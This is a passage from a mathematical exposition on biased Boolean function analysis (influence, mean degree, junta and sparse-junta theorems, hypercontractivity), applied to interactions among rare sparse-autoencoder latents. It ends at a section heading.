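A learner can identify a function's variables without learning the function. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), training on biased inputs identifies which variables a parity uses but is not enough to learn the parity on uniform inputs. Similarly, the OR and XOR of two rare latents have nearly identical single effects, which show that both latents matter but not how they combine. At p = 0.0001, the two functions differ on only one token in 100 million, so telling them apart takes a great deal of text.

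### The lowest-order terms dominate a function of few latents

When p is small, nearly all the variance of a function of a few latents is at the level of the smallest non-empty sets with non-zero Möbius coefficients. For OR and XOR, this is level one, because their on/off polynomials contain single-latent terms. AND's polynomial has no such terms, so nearly all its variance is at a higher level.

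Suppose these smallest sets have d members. Their biased coefficients are close to s^d a(S), so the level-d weight is about p^d times the sum of their squared Möbius coefficients. Larger sets, with j members, have weights of order p^j at most. Sets with j < d members have Möbius coefficients of zero, but the larger sets that contain them give them biased coefficients of order s^j p^(d−j), whose squares are of order p^(2d−j). The weight at every other level is therefore smaller than the weight at level d by at least one factor of p. This is why pairs have most of the weight in the majority function of three rare latents, whose polynomial has no single-latent terms.

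The rule assumes that the Möbius coefficients are of similar size. In x₁ + x₂ + cx₁x₂, the pair's weight is about c²p², and the two single latents have a combined weight of about 2p. At p = 0.0001, the pair interaction would have to be about 140 times as strong as either single effect to account for half the variance.

It also assumes that the latents have similar firing rates. With unequal rates, a set's own weight is a(S)² times the product of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over its members. For two dense latents that each fire on 15% of tokens, this product is 0.016, about 160 times the value for one latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens. The interaction between the two dense latents can therefore outweigh the single effect of the rare one, even if the coefficients are equal.

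### Two definitions of influence

Influence measures how much a function depends on one latent, including through interactions with other latents. Its two common definitions differ by a constant factor in the uniform case but diverge as p becomes small.

In the definition by expected variance, we hold every other latent fixed and redraw latent i, so that it is on with probability p. The function then takes two values that differ by Δᵢf, and its variance is p(1 − p)(Δᵢf)². Averaging over the other latents gives

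Infᵢ(f) = p(1 − p) · E[(Δᵢf)²].

O'Donnell shows that the influence of latent i equals the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i, as do Young and Pfister (2024) in *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions*. This is because averaging over latent i removes every term of the expansion that contains φᵢ and leaves the other terms unchanged. The removed terms add up to the part of f that depends on latent i, and the influence is the average of that part squared.

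The other definition applies to functions with values 0 and 1. Latent i is pivotal on a token if flipping it, from on to off or from off to on, would change the output. Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2021), in *Global hypercontractivity and its applications*, define influence as the probability of being pivotal:

Pivᵢ(f) = P(flipping latent i changes f) = E[(Δᵢf)²].

The second equality holds because Δᵢf can only be −1, 0 or 1. Therefore, Infᵢ(f) = p(1 − p) · Pivᵢ(f). Hatami uses the expected variance and states this relation in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. The factor p(1 − p) is 1/4 in the uniform case and about 1/10,000 in the illustrative dictionary.

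Other conventions add constants. O'Donnell has a factor of 4p(1 − p) because his functions take the values −1 and 1, which quadruples the variance. *Enhanced noise sensitivity, 2D directed polymers and Stochastic Heat Flow* (2025) considers the probability that redrawing a variable changes the output, and proves that for 0/1 functions this is twice the expected variance. When p is small, this probability is much smaller than the probability that the variable is pivotal, because redrawing a rare latent usually leaves it off.

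| Influence of latent 1 (own calculation) | Pivotal, p = 0.5 | Pivotal, p = 0.0001 | Expected variance, p = 0.5 | Expected variance, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| AND of two | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.125 | 0.00000001 |
| OR of two | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.125 | 0.0001 |
| XOR of two | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

The probability of being pivotal doesn't depend on how often latent i fires, because we flip it whatever its state. Since the latents are independent, this probability is also the fraction of the latent's firings on which switching it off would change the output. The expected variance depends on both this probability and how often the latent fires. If a latent that fires on 15% of tokens and one that fires on 0.01% are equally likely to be pivotal, the frequent one has about 1,275 times the expected variance. The pivotal definition is therefore suited to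 studying what a latent does when it fires, and the expected variance to studying how much of the variation across text involves it.

Whether a total influence counts as small depends on which definition of influence the theorem uses. Keevash and colleagues treat a total influence of K/p as small, for a constant K. At p = 0.0001 and K = 1, this allows a total of 10,000, which is only about 1 when influence is defined as expected variance.

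Influence also detects effects that cancel in an average. In the selection function, latent 1 decides whether the output copies latent 2 or latent 3. Its index is zero because switching it on is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. But latent 1 is pivotal whenever latents 2 and 3 differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 0.0002 at p = 0.0001.

For a 0/1 function that is monotone, meaning that switching a latent on never lowers the output, this cancellation cannot happen. The difference Δᵢf is always 0 or 1, so its average, the index of latent i, equals Pivᵢ(f). The latent's own squared coefficient is p(1 − p) · Pivᵢ(f)². Dividing this by the latent's influence gives Pivᵢ(f), so Pivᵢ(f) is the share of the influence that doesn't involve interactions with other latents (own calculation). At p = 0.0001, this share is 99.99% for the OR of two latents and 0.01% for their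 AND.

### Single influences can miss strong pairs

Keevash and colleagues extend influence to sets by averaging (Δ_S f)², the squared difference for the whole set. Under the uniform distribution, they note, a function with small single influences also has small influences for sets. This fails when p is small, and their counterexample is a scaled version of the sum

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x_{m−1}x_m.

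In the illustrative dictionary, this is a sum over 500,000 separate pairs. Flipping latent 1 changes the sum only when latent 2 is on, so the average squared difference for a single latent is 0.0001. For the pair {1,2}, the squared difference is 1 on every token. The function's average square is about 0.005, so the influence relative to that average is 0.02 for a single latent and about 200 for a pair. In the uniform case, the two influences differ only by a factor of two.

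This is a problem for any search that ranks latents by their single influence and then looks for interactions among the highest ones. If the function also has strong additive terms from other latents, those latents will rank first. The search will then miss the latents that matter only in pairs, even though each pair has a large effect whenever both its members fire.

### Mean degree

If we add up the influences of all latents, we count each squared coefficient once for every member of its set. The total influence, in terms of expected variance, is therefore

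Inf(f) = Σᵢ Infᵢ(f) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)².

The variance is the same sum over non-empty sets without the factor |S|. Dividing total influence by variance therefore gives the mean degree, which is the average size of the non-empty sets, weighted by their squared coefficients. Unlike exact degree, mean degree depends on p and gives little weight to terms with tiny coefficients.

Statisticians call this quantity the mean dimension. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) describes it as a marker of how much of a function's complexity comes from interactions among many inputs. It is useful for comparing neural networks because calculating it requires only their inputs and outputs. But estimating it directly takes a lot of computation.

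For two latents, AND has a total influence of 2p²(1 − p) and a variance of p²(1 − p²), so their ratio, the mean degree, is 2/(1 + p). The same calculation gives 2/(2 − p) for OR and 1/(1 − q) for XOR. Each mean degree is 1 plus the level-2 share, because there are only two levels. For k latents, the binomial distributions give mean degrees of k(1 − p)/(1 − p^k) for AND, kp/(1 − (1 − p)^k) for OR, and kr/(1 − (1 − r)^k) for XOR, where r = 4p(1 − p).

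| Mean degree (own calculation) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 1.333 | 1.818 | 1.998 |
| AND of five | 2.581 | 4.500 | 4.995 |
| OR of two | 1.333 | 1.053 | 1.0005 |
| OR of five | 2.581 | 1.221 | 1.002 |
| XOR of two | 2 | 1.220 | 1.002 |
| XOR of five | 5 | 2.017 | 1.008 |

In the uniform case, XOR has the highest mean degree. When the latents are rare, AND has the highest, and XOR's mean degree is close to 1. This means that a sum of the latents' individual effects gives the right answer for XOR on almost all text where the latents fire independently. Computing XOR exactly is no easier, because a correct circuit still has to handle tokens on which several of the latents fire.

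There is also a minimum mean degree for 0/1 functions that are rarely 1. Let μ be the fraction of tokens on which f is 1. Keevash and colleagues cite an inequality that Russo, and independently Kahn and Kalai, proved for every 0/1 function:

p · Σᵢ Pivᵢ(f) ≥ μ · log_p μ.

The two sides are equal only when f is an AND of latents, apart from trivial cases. Multiplying the inequality by 1 − p and dividing by the variance μ(1 − μ) gives a lower bound on mean degree, which is close to log_p μ when p and μ are both small (own calculation). At p = 0.0001, a function that is 1 on one token in 100 million must have a mean degree of at least about 2. If it is 1 on one token in a million, the minimum is about 1.5. A yes/no output rarer than any single latent must therefore involve interactions, but a real-valued score need not, because it can change slightly whenever a single latent fires.

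Hatami proves a limit in the other direction for any function f that can be written as an OR of ANDs, where each AND involves at most k latents and may require some of them to be off. When f is 1, at least one AND is satisfied, and f can become 0 only if we flip a latent in that AND. At most k latents can therefore change f from 1 to 0, so the total influence is at most k, however many ANDs there are. The same argument limits the mean degree to k divided by the probability that f is 0 (own calculation).

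A function's exact degree can be much larger than its mean degree. The OR of 10,000 latents has exact degree 10,000, because the product of all the latents has a Möbius coefficient of −1. If each latent is active with probability p = 0.0001, an average of one is active per token, and the OR is 0 on 37% of tokens. The mean degree is then 1.58, and Hatami's argument with k = 1 gives an upper bound of 2.7.

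### The Russo–Margulis formula

Total influence also determines how the average of a function changes when every latent fires slightly more often. Write E_p[f] for the average at firing rate p. The general form of the Russo–Margulis formula, which Young and Pfister attribute to Rossignol for real-valued functions, is

dE_p[f]/dp = Σᵢ E[Δᵢf].

The proof uses the multilinear extension of f, whose value at (p, …, p) is E_p[f]. Its partial derivative there with respect to variable i is E[Δᵢf], the index of latent i. Raising p raises all the coordinates equally, so by the chain rule the derivative of E_p[f] with respect to p is the sum of these indexes.

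For a monotone 0/1 function, E[Δᵢf] is the probability that latent i is pivotal, and the formula becomes

dE_p[f]/dp = Σᵢ Pivᵢ(f) = Inf(f)/(p(1 − p)).

Keevash and colleagues set the derivative equal to the total influence, whereas Hatami first multiplies the derivative by p(1 − p). Both are correct because they define influence differently.

We can check this identity on the AND of k latents, which equals 1 with probability p^k. The derivative of this probability with respect to p is kp^(k−1). Each latent is pivotal when the other k − 1 are all on, which has probability p^(k−1), so summing over the k latents also gives kp^(k−1).

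XOR is not monotone, so it needs the general form. For two latents, its average is 2p − 2p², with derivative 2 − 4p. Switching on latent 1 raises the output by 1 if latent 2 is off and lowers it by 1 if latent 2 is on, so E[Δ₁f] = 1 − 2p. Latent 2 contributes the same amount, so the total is 2 − 4p, which matches the derivative. At p = 1/2 the derivative is zero even though both latents are always pivotal. At p = 0.0001 it is 1.9996, because the other latent is nearly always off and XOR behaves like a monotone function.

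Mathematicians use the formula to study how abruptly a random graph acquires a property, such as being connected, as the probability of each edge rises. O'Donnell explains that, roughly speaking, the change is abrupt if the total influence is large at the value of p that gives the property a probability of one half.

The formula also implies that if f is monotone and takes the values 0 and 1, its mean degree is the slope of the log-odds that f is 1 against the log-odds that a latent fires (own calculation). When both events are rare, this is nearly the slope of f's frequency against the latent's firing rate on logarithmic axes. Doubling every firing rate then makes the AND of two latents four times as frequent and the OR about twice as frequent, so their mean degrees are about 2 and 1.

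The formula is also useful for functions that are hard to expand. Let f be 1 if more than 100 latents in the illustrative dictionary are active, and 0 otherwise. A latent is pivotal when exactly 100 of the others are active, which happens with probability about 0.04. There are a million latents, so the derivative is about 40,000 and the total influence is about 4. The variance is about 0.25, so the mean degree is about 16. Single latents account for about 64% of the variance, but the rest includes enough weight on very large sets to raise the mean.

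### Many small interactions at once

When a function depends on many latents, the lowest-order terms need not dominate. Suppose that every latent in the illustrative dictionary has an index of size a₁ and every pair has an index of size a₂. The level-1 weight is then

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × a₁² = 100a₁².

The dictionary has about 500 billion pairs, and each contributes p²(1 − p)²a₂², or about 0.00000001a₂². Their total is

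500,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 × a₂² = 5,000a₂².

If a₁ and a₂ are equal, one pair contributes only a ten-thousandth as much variance as one latent, but pairs together contribute 98% of the variance at the first two levels. Pairs and single latents contribute equal total variance when a₂ is about a seventh of a₁.

The weights depend on the number of latents active per token (L0), not the number in the dictionary. With equal firing rates, the total weight is about L0 · a₁² for single latents and (L0²/2) · a₂² for pairs. A token has about 100 active latents and 5,000 active pairs, so the totals are about 100a₁² and 5,000a₂². With an L0 of 10, they would be about 10a₁² and 50a₂², so interactions would have to be stronger for pairs to matter as much.

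Probably only some pairs interact. If their indexes are as large as those of single latents, pairs contribute as much total variance as single latents when 2% of pairs interact. Each latent would then interact with 20,000 others, about two of which are active on an average token. A researcher could test millions of random pairs and correctly conclude that most pairs don't interact, even though interactions account for half the variance at the first two levels.

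If we start from Möbius coefficients instead of indexes, the signs matter. Suppose a function has no single-latent terms and every pair has the same Möbius coefficient c. Each latent belongs to 999,999 pairs, so its index is 999,999 × 0.0001 × c, or about 100c. The level-1 weight is then 100 × (100c)² = 1,000,000c², compared with 5,000c² for pairs, so level 1 has 99.5% of the variance even though the polynomial consists entirely of pair terms.

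This result arises because the function depends only on N, the number of active latents. It equals c times the number of active pairs, or c · N(N − 1)/2. N is usually between 80 and 120, and in that range N(N − 1)/2 is nearly linear. Each additional latent therefore adds about 100c whatever else is active, so a sum of single effects describes the function well.

If instead a random half of the pairs have coefficient c and the rest have −c, the contributions to each latent's index nearly cancel, leaving an index that is typically about 0.1c. The level-1 weight falls to about c², while the level-2 weight is still 5,000c², so pairs account for 99.98% of the variance. The previous function is almost additive on typical tokens, even though its Möbius coefficients have the same size on the same sets.

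The OR of 10,000 latents lies between these extremes. At p = 0.0001, single latents have 58% of the variance, pairs have 29% and triples have 10%. The rule for functions of few latents would make the OR almost additive, since its smallest non-empty sets are single latents. The rule fails here because an average of about one latent in the group is active per token, so two or more are often active together.

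Dense latents change the comparison between individual pairs more than they change the totals. If 100 latents each fire on 15% of tokens, their 4,950 pairs have a combined weight of about 80a₂², small compared with 5,000a₂². But each pair contributes 1.6 million times as much as a pair of latents that fire on 0.01% of tokens. Interactions between dense latents are therefore by far the easiest to notice, even if most of the variance due to pairs comes from other pairs.

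The variance of a 0/1 output is at most 1/4, which also limits how many strong interactions there can be. A pair whose index is at least 1/2 in absolute value contributes at least p²(1 − p)²/4 to the variance, so at most 16 pairs can have an index that large under the uniform distribution. At p = 0.0001, the limit is about 100 million pairs. The OR of 50 million randomly chosen pair interactions reaches about half that limit, with an index of about 0.6 for each pair.

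## Does a simple function of rare features depend on only a few of them?

No, a 0/1 function of rare latents can be almost additive and still depend on thousands of them, or consist of pair interactions and depend on the whole dictionary. Only a few terms of such a function are non-zero on any one token, but the full list of terms can be very long. If every input is instead on half the time, a 0/1 function of low degree depends on only a few inputs, and this is nearly true of a function that is only close to low degree. We could then list the low-degree function's interactions quickly, because they all lie among those few inputs.

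### Juntas in the uniform case

A junta is a function that depends on a bounded number of variables. Nisan and Szegedy proved that every 0/1 function of degree d depends on at most d · 2^(d−1) variables, which is one variable for degree 1 and four for degree 2. A degree-2 function therefore has at most six pairwise interactions.

In the uniform case, this limit follows from influences. If f depends on latent i, the difference Δᵢf is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Such a polynomial is non-zero on at least one in 2^(d−1) patterns, so latent i is pivotal at least that often. The total influence is at most d times the variance, so the pivotal probabilities of all the latents add up to at most d. Therefore f depends on at most d · 2^(d−1) latents.

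The conclusion also holds for rare latents, because exact degree does not depend on p. But a model's outputs are unlikely to have exactly low degree, so we need theorems about functions that are close to low degree.

A function is ε-close to degree d if its weights above level d add up to at most ε. Two 0/1 functions are ε-close to each other if they differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that in the uniform case, a 0/1 function that is ε-close to degree 1 is O(ε)-close to a function of at most one variable, where O(ε) means at most a constant times ε. Kindler and Safra extended this to degree d. *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2024) quotes a later formulation by Keller and Klein, which states that if ε is small enough, a 0/1 function that is ε-close to degree d is 2ε-close to a 0/1 function of degree at most d. By Nisan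 and Szegedy's theorem, the latter function depends on at most d · 2^(d−1) variables.

### What happens to the guarantee as p falls

Kindler and Safra also proved a version for biased variables. For p up to 1/2, a 0/1 function that is ε-close to degree d is O(ε + ε^(5/4)/p^(4d))-close to a junta with O(1/p^(4d)) variables. If p is fixed, the powers of p are constants. Mathematicians still use the degree-1 theorem with p fixed, for instance in *A sharp p-biased product bound for r-cross-intersecting families* (2026).

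At p = 0.0001, however, the limit for degree 1 is about 10^16 variables, ten billion times as many as the illustrative dictionary has. The error term is also useless unless ε is below about 10^(−13). For degree 2 the limit is 10^32 variables. These figures ignore the constants in the theorem, but no reasonable constant would make the theorem useful at this p.

Some of this weakness comes from the method of proof, but a true junta theorem is impossible for rare variables. Dinur and colleagues give the counterexample of a sum of λ/p variables, where λ is small. With λ = 0.1, this is a sum of 1,000 latents:

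x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀.

On average, 0.1 of these latents are active per token. None is active on 90.5% of tokens and exactly one is active on 9%, so the sum is 0 or 1 on all but 0.47% of tokens. Capping the sum at 1 gives the OR of the 1,000 latents. If each latent fires on the name of a different city, the OR is 1 when the token names any of the cities.

| Latents in the OR (p = 0.0001) | OR is 1 | Two or more fire | Variance from single latents |
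|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% of tokens | 0.005% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.47% | 95.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 26.4% | 58.2% |

The OR of 1,000 latents is 0.0042-close to degree 1, but we cannot approximate it that well with a few latents. The best approximation that uses only some of the latents is the OR of those latents, and it is wrong whenever one of the omitted latents fires alone. To bring the error down to 0.42% of tokens, we would need about 950 of the latents.

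In degree 1, this is essentially the only way the junta theorem can fail. Filmus (2014), in *Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube*, proves that a 0/1 function that is ε-close to degree 1 is O(ε)-close to an OR of variables or the negation of one. The OR has at most max(1, C√ε/p) variables, for some constant C. This limit exceeds 1 only when ε is at least about p², the probability that two given latents fire together. Filmus first proves a version for patterns with exactly k variables on, the kind a TopK SAE produces.

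An additive function of this kind is still fairly easy to list, since it has a few thousand single latents and no important interactions. A degree-2 function can be much harder to list. The earlier sum over 500,000 separate pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …, uses every latent in the dictionary. It is 1 on about 0.5% of tokens and exceeds 1 on only one token in 80,000, so it is extremely close to a 0/1 function, but no small set of latents accounts for it.

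### Why rare variables break the usual proofs

The proofs for the uniform case rely on hypercontractive inequalities, which limit how often a low-degree polynomial can be much larger than its typical size. One of them concerns the fourth moment, the average of f⁴. For a polynomial of degree d under the uniform distribution,

E[f⁴] ≤ 9^d · E[f²]².

If a function's only values are −1, 0 and 1, as with the difference Δᵢf of a 0/1 function, its second and fourth moments both equal μ, the fraction of inputs on which it is non-zero. The inequality becomes μ ≤ 9^d μ², so μ is either 0 or at least 1/9^d. Any variable that affects a low-degree 0/1 function must therefore affect it often, and only a few variables can do so.

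For a rare latent, the standardised variable φᵢ is about 100 when the latent fires and nearly 0 otherwise, so its fourth moment is very large (own calculation):

E[φᵢ⁴] = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3.

The fourth moment of a standardised latent is 1 at p = 1/2 and 9,998 at p = 0.0001. For the product of two standardised latents, it is the square of this, about 100 million at p = 0.0001. The factor 9^d would therefore have to grow to about 1/p^d, and the lower limit on μ would fall to about p^d. For degree 2, this allows a function that is non-zero on only one token in 100 million, such as the AND of two latents. Thousands of latents can then each matter on a few tokens.

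Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* that simple examples show no hypercontractive inequality for small p is strong enough for the usual applications. Dinur and colleagues attribute the powers of 1/p in Kindler and Safra's bound to hypercontractivity, and their own proof avoids using it under the biased distribution.

### Sparse juntas

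Dinur and colleagues replace the junta with a sparse junta. This is a polynomial that may use many variables but has only a bounded number of non-zero terms on a typical p-biased input. Suppose f is a 0/1 function that is ε-close to degree d, with p ≤ 1/2. Their theorem gives a polynomial g of degree d such that rounding g to the nearer of 0 and 1 produces a function O(ε)-close to f. The polynomial meets three conditions, in which C depends on d but not on p, ε or the number of variables:

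- On every pattern with at most d latents on, g is 0 or 1.
- For any set T and any number r, there are at most C/p^r ways to add r latents to T and get a set with a non-zero Möbius coefficient.
- At most Cε/p^r patterns with r latents on are minimal failures. In a minimal failure, g is neither 0 nor 1, but it becomes 0 or 1 if we switch off any one or more of the active latents.

Requiring g to be 0 or 1 on every pattern with at most d latents on limits the Möbius coefficients to a fixed finite list. If g is 0 or 1 whenever the only latents on are in S, then a(S) is an integer, and its absolute value is at most 2^(|S|−1) when S is non-empty. In a degree-2 polynomial, the coefficients can therefore only be −1, 0 or 1 for single latents and integers from −2 to 2 for pairs.

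The limit on the number of terms makes g sparse. When T is empty, the limit allows at most C/p^r terms with r latents. Each is non-zero with probability p^r, so a token has on average at most C non-zero terms of each size.

For the sum of 1,000 latents, the minimal failures are the 499,500 patterns with exactly two latents on, where the sum is 2. The theorem allows at most Cε/p² such patterns, which is 100 million times Cε, so ε has to be at least about 0.005/C. This agrees with the direct calculation, in which two or more latents fire on 0.47% of tokens.

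Conversely, rounding any polynomial that meets the three conditions gives a function that is O(ε)-close to degree d. Up to constant factors, the conditions therefore characterize the 0/1 functions that are close to low degree. The earlier version of the work described only some properties of g.

These conditions would fail for biased Fourier coefficients. In the sum over 500,000 pairs, every latent has a non-zero level-1 coefficient, which gives a million terms with one latent. The theorem allows at most 10,000C. The on/off polynomial has no terms with only one latent.

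For monotone functions, the approximation can be an OR of ANDs with at most d latents each, with the same limit on the number of terms. This form is probably the most useful for interpretation, since it is a list of single latents and combinations of latents, any of which makes the output 1.

### How many partners a latent can have

Pairs make the branching factor easier to picture. Suppose latent i appears in pair terms with D partners. On a token where latent i fires, about D · p of these partners also fire. The theorem limits D to C/p, which is 10,000C in the illustrative dictionary, so on average at most C partners fire with latent i. If latent i shared pair terms with every other latent, the average would be 100.

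With C = 1, a latent could interact with 1% of the dictionary. Not every latent can have that many partners, because the total number of interacting pairs is also limited to C/p². For C = 1, that is 100 million pairs, or 0.02% of all pairs in the dictionary. If these were spread evenly over a million latents, each would have 200 partners. The theorem gives no numerical value for C, so these figures only indicate how the limits scale with p.

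Under this guarantee, the complete list of interactions could still contain 100 million pairs, far more than the six in the uniform case but far fewer than 500 billion. Only about one of the listed pairs would be active on a given token, so we could explain what the function does on that token in a few terms, even if a full description of the function took a very large file.

### Functions close to low degree are nearly constant

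A 0/1 function of rare latents that is close to low degree is also strongly biased towards one of its two values. Dinur and colleagues prove that such a function is O(ε^(1/t) + p)-close to a constant. For degree d, t is the largest number for which some polynomial P of degree d equals 0 or 1 at each of 0, 1, …, t − 1 and has P(0) ≠ P(1).

For degree 1 the answer is t = 2, from P(z) = z. For degree 2 it is t = 4, from

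P(z) = z(3 − z)/2,

which has the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 before it drops to −2 at z = 4. To turn this into a function of latents, let z be the number of active latents in a group of 1,000. The polynomial then adds 1 for each active latent and subtracts 1 for each active pair. It is neither 0 nor 1 only when at least four latents in the group fire, which happens on about 4 tokens in a million. The plain sum fails on about 4,700 in a million. Yet both functions are 1 on about 9.5% of tokens, so the degree-2 function comes much closer to satisfying the theorem's hypothesis exactly without being any closer to constant.

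The theorem implies that a yes/no property that holds on half of all tokens can't be close to a low-degree function of latents that all fire rarely. One such property is whether more than 100 latents are active. The theorem doesn't cover dense latents, because it assumes the same small p for every latent. A latent that fires on half of all tokens is itself a balanced function of degree 1.

Dinur and colleagues also prove that f is O(ε^(1/M))-close to a 0/1 function of degree at most d, for some M that depends only on d. This function is a true junta, but the error is much larger. For degree 1 the best M is 2, so an ε of 0.005 gives an error of about 0.07 times a constant. For the 1,000 latents, the constant function 0 is already about as good, since it is wrong on 9.5% of tokens. The best M for higher degrees is unknown.

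### Gluing together small uniform cubes

The proof gets around the failure of hypercontractivity by building the biased cube out of uniform ones. A random set S includes each latent independently with probability 2p. Latents outside S are fixed at 0, and each latent in S is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Each latent is therefore on with probability p, independently of the others, so the result is a p-biased pattern.

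In the illustrative dictionary, S contains about 200 latents, of which about 100 are on. The patterns of these 200 latents form a small uniform cube, with all other latents off. If f is ε-close to degree d on the full biased cube, it is also ε-close to degree d on these small cubes, on average over S. Kindler and Safra's theorem for the uniform case therefore applies to most of them. It gives a local 0/1 function g_S of degree d that approximates f on S. For degree 2, each g_S depends on at most four of the 200 latents.

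The OR of 1,000 latents shows how this can work when f itself is not a junta. About 82% of the sets S contain none of the 1,000 latents, so f is 0 on the whole small cube. Another 16% contain exactly one, so f equals that latent. About 2% contain two or more. So f depends on at most one latent on nearly every small cube, and the other latents appear only when we combine many cubes.

The local functions can be combined only if they agree where their cubes overlap. The proof compares two sets S₁ and S₂ that share a random subset T of about 141 latents but are otherwise independent. When only latents in T are on, both local functions approximate the same values of f. Each depends on a bounded number of latents, so if they differed at all on T, they would differ on a substantial fraction of patterns. Their errors are usually too small to allow this, so the two functions are usually identical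 on T.

The proof then sets the coefficient of each set A in g to the most common coefficient of A among the local functions whose cubes contain A. An agreement theorem shows that g matches most of the local functions, with an error bound that doesn't get worse as p falls.

The vote also explains why g is sparse. A random S contains a given set of r latents with probability (2p)^r. If that set has a non-zero coefficient in g, it must have a non-zero coefficient in at least half of the local functions that include it, because otherwise 0 would have won the vote. Each such set therefore contributes at least (2p)^r/2 terms per local function on average. If no local function has more than K terms, g can have at most 2K/(2p)^r terms with r latents. For degree 1, a local function has at most one single-latent term, so g has at most 2/(2p) = 10,000 such terms (own calculation).

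The preliminary version of the proof, from 2019, relied on an agreement theorem whose own proof contained a mistake. Dinur and colleagues have since corrected the mistake, but the current version instead uses a simpler agreement theorem for juntas, which Dor Minzer suggested. *Agreement tests on graphs and hypergraphs* (2017), by the same three mathematicians, proves a more general theorem in which the local functions need not be juntas. Its main argument constructs a global function that might not be the majority vote, and a separate argument shows that the majority vote also works.

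### If we assume only low total influence

Closeness to low degree is a strong assumption. Low total influence is a weaker one, which limits the mean degree but allows some weight at very high levels. Friedgut proved that, in the uniform case, a 0/1 function whose pivotal probabilities add up to K is still ε-close to a junta with 2^(O(K/ε)) variables. *Approximation of biased Boolean functions of small total influence by DNF's* (2017) describes this result as a structure theorem for balanced functions, which are 1 on roughly half of inputs.

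The theorem fails for rare latents for the same reason as before. The OR of 1,000 latents has a total influence of only 0.09, measured as expected variance, but it isn't close to a function of a few latents. Bourgain found a weaker property that still holds. Roughly, if the total influence is small, there is a small set of latents such that switching them all on raises the average of f noticeably. This would give us one important combination to list, but we would not know how much of the function remained unexplained.

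Hatami's *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) describes the whole function. It replaces the junta with a pseudo-junta, in which the latents that matter can change from one input to another. Each set of latents has a rule that determines, from their values, whether to reveal them. In a K-pseudo-junta, the revealed sets contain K latents on average, and the output depends only on which latents are revealed and what their values are.

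For the OR of 1,000 latents, the rule can reveal each latent that fires. The output is 1 if the rule reveals any latents. The rule reveals an average of 0.1 latents per token, so this OR is a 0.1-pseudo-junta.

Hatami proved that every 0/1 function with total influence I is within ε of a K-pseudo-junta, where

K = exp(10^10 · ⌈I⌉²/ε²)

and ⌈I⌉ is I rounded up to a whole number. The bound depends on neither p nor the number of variables, which is a considerable achievement in theory. But for the illustrative dictionary it has no content. If the rule reveals every active latent, it reveals about 100 per token and gives away the entire pattern, so every function of these latents is a 100-pseudo-junta (own calculation). Hatami's K is at least exp(10^10), whatever the function.

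Pseudo-juntas are more useful for negative results. A K-pseudo-junta has total influence at most 2K, so a large total influence is evidence that no small pseudo-junta describes the function. *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (2026) applies this to algorithms that search for nearly satisfying assignments to certain logical formulas. It proves that, on average over the algorithm's random choices, a constant fraction of the output bits are far from every small junta and every small pseudo-junta.

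### Functions that no small set controls

Keevash and colleagues restore hypercontractivity, but only for global functions. A function is global if fixing the values of a few variables never changes it much. More precisely, for every small set S, the average of (Δ_S f)² must be small relative to the average of f².

The number of active latents, N, is a simple function that depends equally on all million latents. Switching one latent on raises the average of N from 100 to 101, which is a tenth of N's standard deviation. By contrast, switching on any latent in an OR of 1,000 raises the OR's average from 0.095 to 1. After standardising, a single latent has a fourth moment of 9,998, while N has one of 3.01, almost exactly that of a normal distribution, because the rare large values average out when a million latents contribute equally.

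The repaired inequality applies to a noisy version of the function, which replaces f(x) by its average when each latent independently keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise redrawn to be on with probability p. In the classical inequality for fourth moments under the uniform distribution, ρ can be as high as 0.58. The version for global functions that *Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions* (2023) attributes to Keevash and colleagues requires ρ below 0.044 (own calculation from its general condition). Noise multiplies each level-k coefficient by ρ^k, so a ρ this small nearly erases the coefficients of pairs and larger sets. The 2023 paper notes that such a heavy loss prevents some applications, including several to permutations.

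Even so, Keevash and colleagues used the inequality to sharpen Bourgain's theorem and to prove a p-biased invariance principle. Such a principle says that certain polynomials have almost the same distribution of values if we replace the on/off variables with normally distributed ones. A list of the strongest interactions would be of little use for describing a global function, because no small group of latents has much effect on it. Aggregates such as N would describe it better.

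Global functions are therefore almost the opposite of sparse juntas, in which a particular latent or pair of latents usually determines the output when it fires. A model could compute both kinds of function, and the right way to describe an output would depend on which kind produced it.

### What a trained network would have to satisfy

These are theorems about abstract functions, and none of the papers tests their assumptions on a trained network. The theorem of Dinur and colleagues assumes that the latents are independent and fire at equal rates, and that the output takes finitely many values, so we would have to round a next-token score to a few levels. But rounding an additive score generally creates interactions between latents. For example, if the output is 1 when a sum exceeds some threshold, each latent's effect depends on how close the others bring the sum to that threshold.

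Even when a function takes values only from a finite list, it can be much closer to a low-degree function than to any low-degree function that always stays on the list. Dinur and colleagues give the example of the sum ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃ over three latents, where the permitted values are 0, a, b, c and the three sums of two of them. For suitable a, b and c, the sum leaves the list only when all three latents fire, which at p = 0.0001 happens on one token in a trillion. But any additive function that always stays on the list can use at most two latents, so it is wrong on about one token in 10,000.

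A more natural 0/1 output is whether a particular latent at a later layer fires, given the latents at an earlier one. If the later latent fires on one token in 10,000, the constant function 0 already approximates it with an error of 0.0001. The theorem's approximation has an error of a constant times ε, so it is informative only if ε is far below 0.0001. We would therefore have to show that interactions among more than d latents account for a very small share of the output's variance, which is itself only about 0.0001.

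## How much text is needed to see an interaction?

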